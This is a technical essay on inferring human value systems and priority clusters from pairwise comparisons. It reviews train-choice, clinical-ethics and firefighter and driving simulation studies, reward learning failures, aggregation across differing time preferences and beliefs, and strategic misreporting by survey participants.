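The data came from an older survey in which 388 travellers each made nine choices between two train trips, 3,492 choices in all. Each trip had four features: travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed that the values of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided the choices. The program learned a score for each value from the four features, and a set of weights for each cluster.

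With one value system for everyone, the program reproduced 80.7 per cent of the travellers' choices. Two value systems raised this to 81.5 per cent and three to 84.5 per cent, averaged over ten runs. The researchers' trade-off score was highest for two clusters, but they chose three because the gain from one to two was small. The table describes the three clusters.

| Main value | Travellers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices reproduced | On business | Shopping |
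|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| *Everyone* | *388* | | *84.5%* | *9%* | *8%* |

The two most similar value systems disagree on 43 per cent of the pairs, so the three differ substantially in what they predict.

The program was not given people's reasons for travelling, so the last two columns offer an independent check. The time cluster contains about 20 of the roughly 37 business travellers, whereas a random group of 88 would contain about 8, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The link between cost and shopping is much weaker. Only six of the 38 people in the cost cluster (16 per cent) were shoppers, and a random group of 38 would include six or more about 8 per cent of the time. Travellers in the cost cluster also had lower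 incomes than average and were less likely to have a car, which fits a concern about price.

Even the link between business travel and cluster may reflect the trip more than the traveller. Someone whose employer pays for the ticket has a reason to choose the fast train, whatever they would choose when travelling for leisure. The survey recorded only one purpose per traveller, so we cannot tell from the data whether the same person would fall into a different cluster on another trip.

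### How much the train data can show

The learned scores also reproduced every judgement about the individual values, giving a coherence of 1.0. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues derived these judgements from rules rather than collecting them from travellers. Under these rules, the faster trip is better for time, the cheaper trip is better for cost, and a trip with both a shorter headway and fewer changes is better for comfort. A network that receives travel time and cost as inputs can easily learn to rank trips by them. The perfect coherence is therefore not evidence that travellers agree on what the values mean.

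The rule for comfort left 28 per cent of the pairs unranked, because neither trip was better on both headway and changes, so the program could rank these pairs either way. Travellers could also most easily disagree about the meaning of comfort on these pairs, since one person may hate changing trains and another may hate waiting. When one value system had to serve everyone, comfort received a weight of 0.99, and the researchers suspect that the freedom to rank these pairs either way contributed to this result. The same freedom may partly explain the size of the large comfort cluster.

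The data also did not determine the number of clusters, since the program always used as many as it was allowed, even when the maximum was 12. The content of the clusters also depended on how strictly the program had to respect the rules about values. In one run without the mechanism that puts coherence first, 166 travellers divided their weight equally between cost and comfort, 149 cared mostly about comfort, and 73 cared almost only about cost. No cluster gave time a weight above 0.12, so none matched the group linked to business trips. Coherence in this run was between 0.79 and 0.92, depending on the value, and the clusters reproduced 86.4 per cent of the choices.

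Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also fitted one ordinary reward to all the choices, using the same kind of network but without the rules about values. It reproduced 96.4 per cent of the choices, but its coherence was around or below 0.5, so its internal scores no longer represented time, cost or comfort. On these choices, the readable model was about 16 percentage points less accurate with one value system and 12 with three. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values.

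Another explanation is that the network partly memorised the answers. It had more than 2,500 adjustable numbers for 3,492 choices, and no two travellers judged the same pair, so no answer directly contradicted another. The researchers describe no test of this reward or the clusters on choices held back from training. If the pooled reward also predicted 96 per cent of new choices, travellers would hardly differ once the reward was flexible enough, and clusters would have little left to explain. If its accuracy fell to 80 per cent, the comparison would not be evidence against clusters.

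### Whether people mean the same thing by a value

The train study does not settle whether people share meanings of values, and evidence from other fields is mixed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite medicine as a field of near-consensus. It is a good test because clinicians learn the same four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

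Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, tried to write down what these principles mean precisely enough for a program to use. They spent several months in discussion with three doctors at a Barcelona hospital. For beneficence and non-maleficence, they arrived at a general equation:

alignment = G(g₁(c₁, c₁′) + g₂(c₂, c₂′) + …)

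Here c₁ is the patient's state before treatment on one criterion, such as pain, frailty or expected survival, and c₁′ is the state afterwards. Each function g rates the change on one criterion, and G turns the total into a degree of alignment. Choosing these functions was slow and difficult. The doctors agreed on three norms for autonomy: inform the patient, respect the patient's wishes, and do not coerce or persuade. They found no clear norms for justice.

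Even if three colleagues agree after months of discussion, other doctors may mean something different by the same words. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore propose a questionnaire in which many doctors and nurses judge invented patient cases. A program would then search for the functions that best fit their answers, and researchers could compare hospitals, countries and cultures.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The team wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with the help of a language model and had physicians review them. Each dilemma offers two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them leave. Eight physicians then labelled whether each recommendation promotes, violates or is neutral towards each of the four principles, with two or three physicians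 per case. They did not see the original labels. Two physicians gave the same label only 59 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53.

Most of these disagreements (83 per cent) were mild, in that one physician saw a principle at stake and the other did not. Only about 7 per cent of all pairs of labels pointed in opposite directions. Physicians who had to say which of two recommendations was better for autonomy might therefore agree more often than these labels suggest.

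Mild disagreement about meanings can still change the conclusions about priorities. To estimate a decider's weights, Chandak and colleagues code the labels as +1, 0 and −1 and subtract one recommendation's codes from the other's. This gives a difference Δ for each principle. They then fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

where p is the share of times the decider chooses the first recommendation. When they replaced the original labels with those of the eight physicians, all the choices stayed the same but the weights moved. The highest-ranked principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 language models in the study, and the full order of the four for only 2. These were the choices of language models, but the calculation for people is identical. If a reviewer decides that an unauthorised rescue is neutral towards procedure, a firefighter who chooses it no longer appears to sacrifice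 procedure for rescue.

The researcher's choice of values also partly determines whether a disagreement counts as one about meaning or about importance. Two doctors may agree that beneficence covers both pain and survival but differ on how much each counts. A program that treats beneficence as one value will record this as a disagreement about its meaning. If the researcher splits it into "less pain" and "longer survival", the doctors will agree on both meanings and differ in the weights they give them. The same would happen if the train study replaced comfort with headway and changes. High coherence is therefore easier to reach with narrow values, but they require a longer list and more questions for each participant.

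### Groups or a continuum

Even if people share meanings, their priorities may be spread evenly, with no gaps between groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect groups because culture influences people's priorities. But a common culture could also produce a smooth spread of priorities around a shared average.

A clustering program will divide a smooth spread into clusters anyway, and the result can look excellent. Take the fire crew's three courses (following procedure, P; the middle course, M; and rescue at any cost, R) and suppose that the weights on procedure in a large crowd are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The 40 per cent with weights above 0.6 rank the courses P, M, R. The 40 per cent with weights below 0.4 rank them R, M, P. The remaining 20 per cent put M first and agree with one of these rankings on two pairs out of three. If the program uses two value systems and nobody makes errors,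 then

representativeness = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.93

and conciseness is 1, the highest possible value. Yet the crowd contains no groups at all. Someone with a weight of 0.61 has far more in common with someone at 0.59 than with someone at 1.

A histogram of people's weights can reveal gaps only if the researcher measures each person's weight accurately. Suppose a participant with a weight w on procedure compares courses like P and R, whose scores differ by 2w − 1. At a temperature of 1 and a weight near one half, the standard error of the estimated weight after n answers is about 1/√n. Nine answers, the number in the train study, give a standard error of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. If half the crowd had a weight of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, the histogram would show a single hump until each person had given about 25 answers. More consistent participants need fewer answers. A model of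 the whole crowd can also use patterns across many people, but its results then depend more heavily on its assumptions about errors.

When each person gives few answers, errors can also produce false clusters. Suppose that all 388 travellers share one value system, which matches 80 per cent of their answers. Now add a fictitious value system that disagrees with it on four of each traveller's nine pairs, roughly the share in the study. If those four pairs are close calls, on which only 70 per cent of answers follow the shared system, then 8.4 per cent of the travellers, or about 33 people, will by chance agree with the fictitious system on at least three of the four. The program will assign them to the fictitious system, which will match about 83 per cent of their answers.

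This imaginary cluster is nearly as large as the cost cluster in the train study and fits its members about as well. Size and fit are therefore weak evidence that a cluster is real, though this does not show that the cost cluster is spurious. The imaginary cluster would fail a test on new choices, because its value system would predict only about 62 per cent of its members' next answers, while the shared value system would predict 80 per cent.

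Errors in people's choices also make it harder to place them in the right group, even when the groups are real. If two value systems disagree on four pairs of trajectories and each person follows their own system 80 per cent of the time on those pairs, about 3 per cent of people fit the wrong system better and another 15 per cent fit both equally well. With twenty such pairs, fewer than 1 per cent of people fall into either category.

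Even 50 choices may not be enough to identify one person's priorities when several values are at stake. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, 25 physicians each made one choice in all 50 dilemmas. The researchers tested whether each physician's four weights differed from equal weights and found a significant difference for only 11. The other 14 may have had unequal priorities that the data were too sparse to reveal.

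The 11 significant results do not show that physicians differ from one another, either. The panel as a whole favoured autonomy, with 43.7 per cent of the total weight, so a physician could differ from equal weights by sharing the panel's priorities. The physicians did disagree about what to do, since in 24 of the 50 dilemmas no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same recommendation. But each physician saw each dilemma only once, so it is hard to distinguish lasting differences in values from choices that the same physician might have reversed if asked again.

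### Whether preferences can stand in for values

All these studies infer people's values from their choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and that a preference contains much less information than these do. They call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. Concepts such as honesty, beauty or health are "thick" because they describe something as well as judging it. Someone who records only that a firefighter prefers P to R cannot tell whether the firefighter respects the procedure, fears for the crew or expects the rescue to fail. These reasons would lead to different choices if the situation changed.

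The practice they criticise is common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79 per cent neither define nor describe values, and that 82 per cent use preferences as a substitute for them. The second figure is less surprising given that they drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, including the one by Christiano and colleagues on learning from comparisons. The annotators also often disagreed about these concepts, although the team had written the questions together. On average, two annotators agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values, and only 53 per cent of the time on whether it treats them as thin or thick.

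Asking separate questions about each value answers part of the objection. If a participant says that P is better for procedure, worse for rescue and better overall, the researcher learns something about why the participant prefers it. The program can then score a course that nobody has seen on each value, and explain its prediction in terms that the participant can dispute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves see much in favour of treating values as the features that a reward function combines, but they have two reasons for thinking that this is not enough.

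A weighted sum always ranks two options or scores them as equal, but people sometimes cannot compare them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. You may be unable to say which is better, yet not think they are equally good. A small improvement to one option can show the difference. If a participant thought P and R were exactly tied, they would prefer a version of P with slightly less damage to the building over R. A participant who cannot compare P with R will probably remain undecided. A program that records both answers as ties will predict a preference for the improved P that the undecided participant does not have.

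The other reason is that some values are hard to reduce to observable features. To judge whether an action is helpful, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do. To judge whether a crew kept its promise to return for someone, you have to know what it promised earlier. A reward for each state and action can account for this only if the state includes the promise. Asking participants a separate question about helpfulness records their judgement, but the program can reproduce that judgement only if its inputs contain the necessary information.

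Their own model of human decisions has three stages. People evaluate the options on each value, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide. Their paper mentions multi-objective reinforcement learning, with one reward per value, as one way to implement this, so the clustering approach is closer to their position than a pooled reward is. The main difference is in the second stage. A cluster has one fixed set of weights, while in their model the weighing can vary with the context, give some values absolute priority, or leave two options unranked.

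Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept ordinary rewards for narrow decisions in which people readily trade one value for another. One of their examples is travel planning, where people trade time against comfort. The train study is therefore an easy case, and we would learn little from its success about firefighters or doctors, who may refuse some trades altogether.

Their alternative is to align a system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. Participants would then say what a good fire crew ought to do, rather than what they prefer. This might remove some differences, but the physicians in the clinical study all answered in the same professional role and were still deeply divided on about half of the dilemmas. People would also have to negotiate the standards, and the negotiators would still need to know where people disagree and whether they disagree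 about what a value means or how important it is.

### A study that would test both claims

A decisive study would ask the same people to compare whole trajectories, both on single values and overall. For example, several hundred firefighters could watch simulated operations and all compare the same 60 or so pairs, once for each value and once overall. The questions about values should come in a separate session, since people who like a trajectory overall may rate it highly on everything. Participants could also answer that they can't compare two trajectories, and would later see slightly improved versions of them. The workload would be considerable, since the physicians needed about an hour for 50 written cases with a single answer each.

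The researchers would test whether people share meanings by asking them to compare some pairs again after a few weeks. If two people mean the same thing by "professionalism" and make mistakes equally often, they should agree with each other as often as each agrees with their own earlier answers. Suppose people repeat their own answers 90 per cent of the time but agree with others only 70 per cent. Carelessness cannot explain the difference, so the program should learn separate meanings before it compares anyone's weights.

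To test for groups, the researchers would hold back a fifth of each person's overall choices and see which model predicts them best. The models would be one value system for everyone, a few clusters, a continuous spread of individual weights, and a flexible reward without named values. If the clusters predicted as well as individual weights, treating people as members of groups would lose little. If individual weights did clearly better, the clusters would only be a convenient way to divide a continuous spread. If the flexible reward predicted better than all the others, the list of values or the weighted sum would be missing something that matters to people.

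The same firefighters should then judge a different kind of incident, such as a flood instead of a fire. If the members of a cluster stay together across both kinds of incident, the cluster probably reflects lasting priorities. If people change clusters with the incident, the clusters represent types of situation, and the weights should depend on the situation instead of the person.

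## Whether a reward that fits the answers produces the wanted behaviour

A reward can predict people's comparisons well and still train a bad policy. The test comparisons usually come from the same collection of trajectories as the training data, whereas policy training searches all possible behaviour for the highest reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured both the predictions and the resulting policies in two simulations.

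### Firefighters and a car

Each state in the firefighter simulation describes how fierce the fire is, how many occupants remain, whether the equipment is ready, how much the crew knows and how healthy the firefighter is. The five actions are evacuating people, containing the fire, attacking it aggressively, preparing equipment and gathering information. Each action scores between −1 and 1 on professionalism and on proximity. For example, gathering information for the first time scores 1 on professionalism and −0.5 on proximity. A run lasts up to 50 steps, but an efficient crew needs only about ten.

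In the other simulation, a car drives through a grid of roads. The three values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumpy areas).

The researchers created simulated participants by training policies on the true rewards with 50 evenly spaced sets of weights. Five sets were enough to produce every Pareto-optimal policy they found for the firefighters, and 14 were enough for the car. They used each of these sets as the value system of three participants in the firefighter simulation and two in the car simulation, for totals of 15 and 28.

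Each participant had 200 trajectories. Of these, 80 per cent came from the best policy for that participant's weights, with an occasional random action, and the rest came from a fully random policy. The participant compared 200 random pairs of these trajectories overall and 200 on each value. Half of the answers served as training data and half as test data.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran three learning methods ten times each. SVSL, the offline clustering method, used only the fixed training data. SVSL-P, the online version, also collected answers about new trajectories while it trained the policy. The third method was PbMORL. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) tested it with a "scripted teacher", a program that uses the true rewards to compare trajectories under any given weights. PbMORL doesn't form clusters, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues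 gave it as many evenly spaced sets of weights as there were participants. They then matched each participant to the best-fitting set and dropped the sets that matched no one.

### Measuring the policies

Hypervolume measures how much a set of policies achieves on all the values together. With two values, each policy covers a rectangle between a fixed reference point and its scores, and the hypervolume is the total area covered. The reference point for the firefighters is zero on both values, so a policy that scores 7 on professionalism and 4 on proximity covers an area of 28. Adding a policy that scores 5 on both raises the total only to 33, because the rectangles overlap. A policy with a negative score on either value adds nothing.

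One good policy can therefore account for most of the hypervolume, even if it suits only some of the participants. Maximum utility loss is more sensitive to whether some participants are poorly served. It is the largest gap, across all sets of weights, between the weighted total of the best true policy and that of the best learned policy. In the example of the ten-person crew, suppose a program learned only to follow procedure (P) and to rescue at any cost (R). The maximum utility loss would be 0.1, which occurs at equal weights, where the missing middle course (M) scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.5. If the program learned only P, the loss would be 1, for someone who cares only about rescue.

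The next table gives the averages for the firefighters. The last two columns cover only the policies of the final clusters.

| Method | Held-out overall answers reproduced | Clusters | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the true rewards | – | – | 40.52 | 0 |
| SVSL (offline) | 91.5% | 2 | 0 | 46.65 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 2 to 4 | 31.39 | 1.24 |
| SVSL-P (online) | 96.8% | 4 or 5 | 38.83 | 0.17 |

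The offline method predicted more than nine in ten held-out answers correctly, but the hypervolume of its policies was zero in all ten runs. PbMORL's policies were far better, although it predicted the answers only slightly better. A researcher who checked only the held-out answers would not have known that the offline policies were useless.

We can partly infer what these policies did from the size of the utility loss. The best weighted totals in this simulation are roughly between 5 and 7.5, so a loss of 46.65 implies a total of about −40. The crew can lose at most one point per step, so it must have continued for at least 40 steps and lost close to a full point on most of them. According to the reward table, the crew loses a full point on both values in a step if it does something pointless, such as evacuating an empty building or preparing equipment that is already prepared, or if the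 firefighter is incapacitated.

### Behaviour that nobody compared

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say only that the offline rewards "failed to generalize" to the simulation's dynamics, but the makeup of their training data suggests how this could happen. About 64 per cent of the pairs consisted of two nearly optimal trajectories, 32 per cent of one nearly optimal and one random trajectory, and 4 per cent of two random ones. Nearly optimal crews seldom do anything pointless, and random crews mix pointless actions with useful ones, so the data would hardly ever include a trajectory in which a crew prepares its equipment 50 times in a row.

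Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives 0.2 instead of −1 for preparing equipment that is already prepared. An efficient run of ten steps at 0.6 each scores 6. A random run might contain ten useful steps at 0.5 each, five repeated preparations, and five other pointless steps at −1 each. Its true total is −5 and its learned total is 1, so the learned reward still correctly ranks the efficient run higher. But a crew that spends 50 steps preparing equipment that is already prepared gets a learned total of 10, more than the efficient run's 6. The trained policy will choose this behaviour, although its true total is −50.

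An error like this has little effect on predictions because the action makes up only a small part of any trajectory in the data, but policy training produces a run that consists entirely of that action. Online questions can correct the error, since this useless run will soon appear among the new trajectories. The model assigns a probability of 0.98 to a participant preferring it to the efficient run, so the loss is large when the participant chooses the efficient run. Because the mistaken reward occurs 50 times in the trajectory, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 is enough to put the efficient run ahead.

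Mu and colleagues prove that a learned reward leads to the best policy for every set of weights if it ranks trajectories of every length exactly as the teacher does. The offline reward did not meet this condition, because it was trained only to match a sample of answers about one collection of trajectories. PbMORL deals with imprecise rewards by collecting more answers during training, as SVSL-P does. Mu and colleagues report that it outperformed training on the true rewards in an energy management task and a motorway driving task. The optimal policy for a learned reward cannot score higher on the true reward than the true reward's own optimal policy, so this result must reflect imperfect policy training.

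Comparing clips instead of complete trajectories adds another difficulty, because the better clip may come from the worse trajectory. Mu and colleagues calculate how long clips must be to rule this out. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, every weighted reward lies between −1 and 1, and the scores of any two clips differ by at least 1. The clips must then be at least 528 steps long, so that later rewards can change the difference by no more than 1. With clips of a second or two, like those Christiano and colleagues used, the better clip may still come from the worse trajectory.

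### Mixed results with online questions

The car simulation gave less clear-cut results. Here the hypervolume is in units of 100,000.

| Method | Held-out overall answers reproduced | Clusters | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the true rewards | – | – | 1.233 | 0 |
| SVSL (offline) | 77.1% | 1 to 5 | 0.475 | 18.56 |
| PbMORL | 89.0% | 5 to 9 | 1.191 | 1.78 |
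| SVSL-P (online) | 90.8% | 4 to 6 | 1.175 | 1.52 |

PbMORL had a slightly higher hypervolume than SVSL-P but also a higher utility loss. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so neither method clearly produced better policies. Hypervolume is a lenient measure here because the reference point is low, at −40 for one value and −50 for the other two. Even the poor offline policies covered 39 per cent of the volume reached with the true rewards.

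SVSL-P found only four to six clusters for 14 value systems, although it could have used 15, and it reproduced 74.8 per cent of the held-out answers about comfort. Its policies nevertheless reached 95 per cent of the benchmark hypervolume. A reward can therefore predict some answers badly without making the policies much worse, as long as the errors don't change the best course of action.

Even in the firefighter simulation, where SVSL-P did best, only 47.1 per cent of its cluster weights led to a policy that was exactly Pareto-optimal by the true rewards, compared with 40.8 per cent for PbMORL. Most of the others must have come close, given the utility loss of 0.17. In some runs, two clusters with different preferences led to the same policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that different weights often rank the available trajectories almost identically, which would also explain why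 the number of clusters varied between runs.

Neither measure shows how well each participant fares. The maximum utility loss assumes that everyone gets the learned policy that suits them best, but participants get the policy of their assigned cluster. A better test would calculate how much utility each of the 28 car participants loses under their cluster's policy compared with the best policy for their true weights.

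### How many questions the online method asked

The nearly four million firefighter answers that SVSL-P required came from about 1.32 million comparisons with three answers each. In the car simulation, 15 participants compared 200 pairs in each of 250 rounds, for a total of 750,000 comparisons with four answers each, or about 107,000 answers per participant. At three seconds per answer, each participant would need 89 hours.

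The real people who worked with Christiano and colleagues spent at most five hours on an experiment. At four seconds per answer, a firefighter could compare 1,500 pairs in that time, judging each pair on both values and overall. The average simulated firefighter compared 88,000 pairs. A real firefighter would complete fewer than 1,500 if they had to watch whole trajectories instead of short clips.

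The online method's better policies may be due to the new trajectories, the larger number of answers, or both. The offline method had 100 overall comparisons from each firefighter, or 1,500 in all, and the online method had about 880 times as many. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving the offline method 1.32 million comparisons of trajectories from the original collection. If the mechanism described above is right, the policies would still be poor, because more pairs of the same kind would rarely show a crew repeating one useless action.

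SVSL-P's questions are easier to answer than PbMORL's, but it requires more of them. Based on the researchers' settings, PbMORL required about 1.5 million answers for the firefighter task, fewer than half as many as SVSL-P.

It seems possible to collect fewer answers. In the firefighter simulation, the memory for online comparisons holds 10,000 entries, and each round adds 3,300. Unless the program keeps a separate memory for each participant, it discards an answer after about three rounds. In that time, each answer is used to train the rewards only once or twice on average. Answers from real people are expensive, so it would make sense to keep every one and use it many times.

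The program could also ask fewer people about errors that affect everyone. All 15 firefighters agree that evacuating an empty building is bad for both values, so one person's answers could correct that part of the grounding for every cluster. The program could then question the whole group only about trajectories on which the value systems differ.

The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which compares a trained policy with an older or rule-based one, is designed for rewards that are mostly right. It keeps the original reward and learns a correction g for each step. With g(A) for the total correction along trajectory A, the program minimises

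L = L_pref + λ₁ · (average of g(A)² + g(B)² over pairs that the original reward ranks correctly) + λ₂ · (average of g(preferred trajectory)² over the other pairs)

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other two terms. The middle term discourages changes where the original reward already ranks trajectories as people do. Where the rankings differ, the program could raise the score of the trajectory people prefer or lower the score of the other one. The last term favours lowering the score, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe that most harmful errors give bad behaviour too high a reward. The program gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂, so it can still learn the right reward if this belief is wrong.

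The crew that prepares its equipment 50 times is an example of this kind of error. A researcher could therefore start from the rewards that SVSL learned offline and repair them with a few online questions. So far, the repair method has been tested on one reward for one set of preferences. To extend it to several clusters, a researcher would have to decide whether an answer corrects the meaning of a value or the cluster's weights.

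### Combining people who discount the future differently

Even with better questions, sometimes no ordinary reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, produces the behaviour a group wants. All the participants in the car simulation used the same discount factor, 0.99, but real people may differ in how much they care about later rewards. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that a combined reward for people who differ in this way generally has to depend on what happened earlier as well.

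His example has two objectives, work and play, which could also belong to two people sharing a robot. Each day the robot either plays with the first person or works for the second. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the first person, who has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the second, who has a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows the discounted totals for four plans.

| Plan | First person | Second person | Sum |
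|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work forever. But the situation is the same the next morning, so the same calculation again favours one more day of play. A robot that recalculates every morning will play every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

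The problem is not specific to this example. Suppose the combined score is a weighted sum of the two people's scores, as Harsanyi's argument requires, with weights w₁ and w₂ that are the same in every state. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences that a choice tomorrow will make to the two people, measured from tomorrow onwards. Seen from today, the choice changes the combined score by

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

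where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two discount factors. If the combined reward has a discount factor γ of its own, the same change must equal

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

If both weights are nonzero, the two expressions can agree for all D₁ and D₂ only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. So when people's discount factors differ, no fixed nonzero weights can ensure that today's plan for tomorrow will still be the best one tomorrow. Pitis's full proof also covers cases where the discount depends on the state and action.

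The loss from using an ordinary reward can be large or small. The robot's situation never changes, so an ordinary reward gives play and work one fixed number each, and the best policy under it always repeats the action with the higher number. If a researcher adds up the two people's daily rewards, play gets 0.5 and work gets 0.3, so the robot plays every day and the sum is 1.00. If the researcher instead evaluates whole policies using each person's own discount factor, the robot works every day and the sum is 3.00, which is 6 per cent below the best plan. Pitis leaves open how large this loss typically is.

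Different discount factors can also cause errors while a program is still learning people's weights. Suppose a participant cares equally about procedure and rescue but has a discount factor of 0.5. In the trajectories they compare, any gain for procedure comes immediately and any gain for rescue comes three steps later. In their answers, a point for rescue then counts only 0.125 times as much as a point for procedure. A program that assumes no discounting will infer weights of 0.89 on procedure and 0.11 on rescue, and wrongly place the participant in the cluster that favours procedure.

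### Weights that remember

Pitis solves the problem of consistency by letting the weights change. After each step, the program multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1. After a day of play they are 0.5 and 0.9, so another day of play is worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27, and the robot starts working. The second person's weight relative to the first's grows by a factor of (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8, after three steps and about 357 after ten.

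This doesn't require storing the whole history. The program adds one number per person to the state, and updates it by

yᵢ ← yᵢ · γᵢ / γ

Each person's current weight is their starting weight times yᵢ. In the expanded state, the combined reward is again an ordinary reward function, so existing training methods can use it. Its discount factor γ still has to be chosen, and Pitis warns that this choice is a value judgement.

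The result is consistent, but many people would find it unfair. The impatient person gets one day of play and never another, even though they would enjoy it just as much the next day. Pitis describes this as a dictatorship of the first moment, because preferences on the first day decide everything that follows. He proposes two compromises.

One option is to commit to a plan for a limited number of steps and then reset the weights. If the robot resets every ten days, it will play on one day in ten, which gives the first person regular attention. This lowers the sum, judged from the first day, by about 5 per cent, from 3.20 to about 3.04.

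The other, which Pitis calls historical discounting, gradually brings the weights back towards their current starting values:

yᵢ ← η · yᵢ · γᵢ / γ + (1 − η) · wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the starting weight that person i would get if the plan began now, and η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the first day's preferences determine the whole plan, while at η = 0 each day's preferences determine that day's action. Pitis tests this on a version of the example where preferences shift over ten days towards occasional play. At η = 1 the robot plays once and then works forever, for a total of 3.200 as judged on the first day. At η = 0.9 it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, for a total of 3.105. At η = 0 it plays for the first five days and then every tenth day, for a total of 2.635. A moderate allowance for later preferences therefore lowers the total only slightly in this example.

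A researcher can avoid the issue by using one discount factor for everyone, as in the car simulation, but then the reward no longer reflects how much each person cares about the future. Training a separate policy for each person also avoids it, as long as each policy uses that person's own discount factor. Neither option works for a fire crew that shares a single policy if the policy is supposed to account for how much each member cares about the future.

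### Combining people who expect different things

Differing beliefs shift the weights in a similar way. Harsanyi assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Pitis notes, citing Desai and colleagues, that his argument fails when people's probabilities differ.

Suppose the ten-person crew must agree on a plan before a shift, and the plan may depend on whether the wind turns. The wind has no effect on how anyone scores the three courses. The six who favour procedure think that the wind will turn with a probability of 0.9, while the four who favour rescue put it at 0.2. Each person judges a plan by its expected score under their own beliefs. To maximise the sum of these expected scores, the crew has to choose the course for each kind of weather that maximises

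Σᵢ pᵢ · Sᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that person i gave to that weather and Sᵢ is the person's score for the course. Whoever predicted the weather better gets more weight. If the wind turns, each of the six counts 4.5 times as much as each of the four, and the crew follows P. If it doesn't, each of the four counts eight times as much as each of the six, and the crew follows R.

All ten people prefer this plan to always following M, which they score at 0.6. The six expect 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the four expect 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. But the plan's results depend on the wind, and the two groups' beliefs about it cannot both be right. The six do at least as well as under M only if the true probability is 0.75 or more, and the four only if it is 0.375 or less. If it is 0.5, everyone's expected score is only 0.5.

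Pitis similarly argues that a proposal by Desai and colleagues leads to worse results for the group when the system has better information than the people it serves. He therefore recommends trying to bring people's probabilities closer together, and says a designer could justify evaluating everyone's preferences with a single set of probabilities, such as the system's own. In the example, any shared probability makes M the best course in both kinds of weather. Evaluating preferences this way still requires separating what people want from what they expect, which comparisons alone often don't do.

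## Whether people have reason to answer falsely

People can also lie about what they want when they compare trajectories. Anyone who knows how a program combines the answers and can guess what other people will say may get a better result by answering falsely.

Suppose a pooled reward for the fire crew is fitted to error-free answers. If everyone is honest, the crew follows procedure (P), which the four people who favour rescue score at 0.1. These four truly rank rescue at any cost (R) first, then the middle course (M), then P. They could instead claim to prefer M to R, while still saying that both are better than P.

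| Course | Borda count, honest answers | Borda count after the four's lie |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| M | 0.500 | 0.633 |
| R | 0.433 | 0.300 |

M now wins, and each of the four scores it at 0.6. None of them could have done this alone, because at least three people must lie to put M ahead of P. Their lies also raise the sum of all ten people's scores from 4.6 to 6.0, so false answers can benefit the whole group.

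The six who favour procedure can answer falsely too. If three of them claim to prefer R to M, P wins whatever the four say. But if all six make this claim and the four answer honestly, R wins, the course the six like least.

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that, in reward learning generally, people may gain by misreporting their preferences, because a reward function fitted to pooled comparisons follows the Borda count. The Borda count is known to have this weakness, and they cite the philosopher Michael Dummett on it.

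When people make errors, they can gain even without stating a false preference. At a temperature of 1, honest answers lead to M. If the four always choose the course they prefer, the Borda counts become 0.60 for R, 0.51 for M and 0.39 for P, and R wins. If the six then do the same, P wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that pooled rewards are open to this kind of exaggeration whenever answers are noisy. It also proves that nobody has a reason to lie when a pooled reward is fitted to error-free answers, but it measures the result by "impact", an average of the feature differences between options, weighted by how far the fitted probabilities are from one half. The four care about which course the crew follows, so this proof doesn't rule out their lie.

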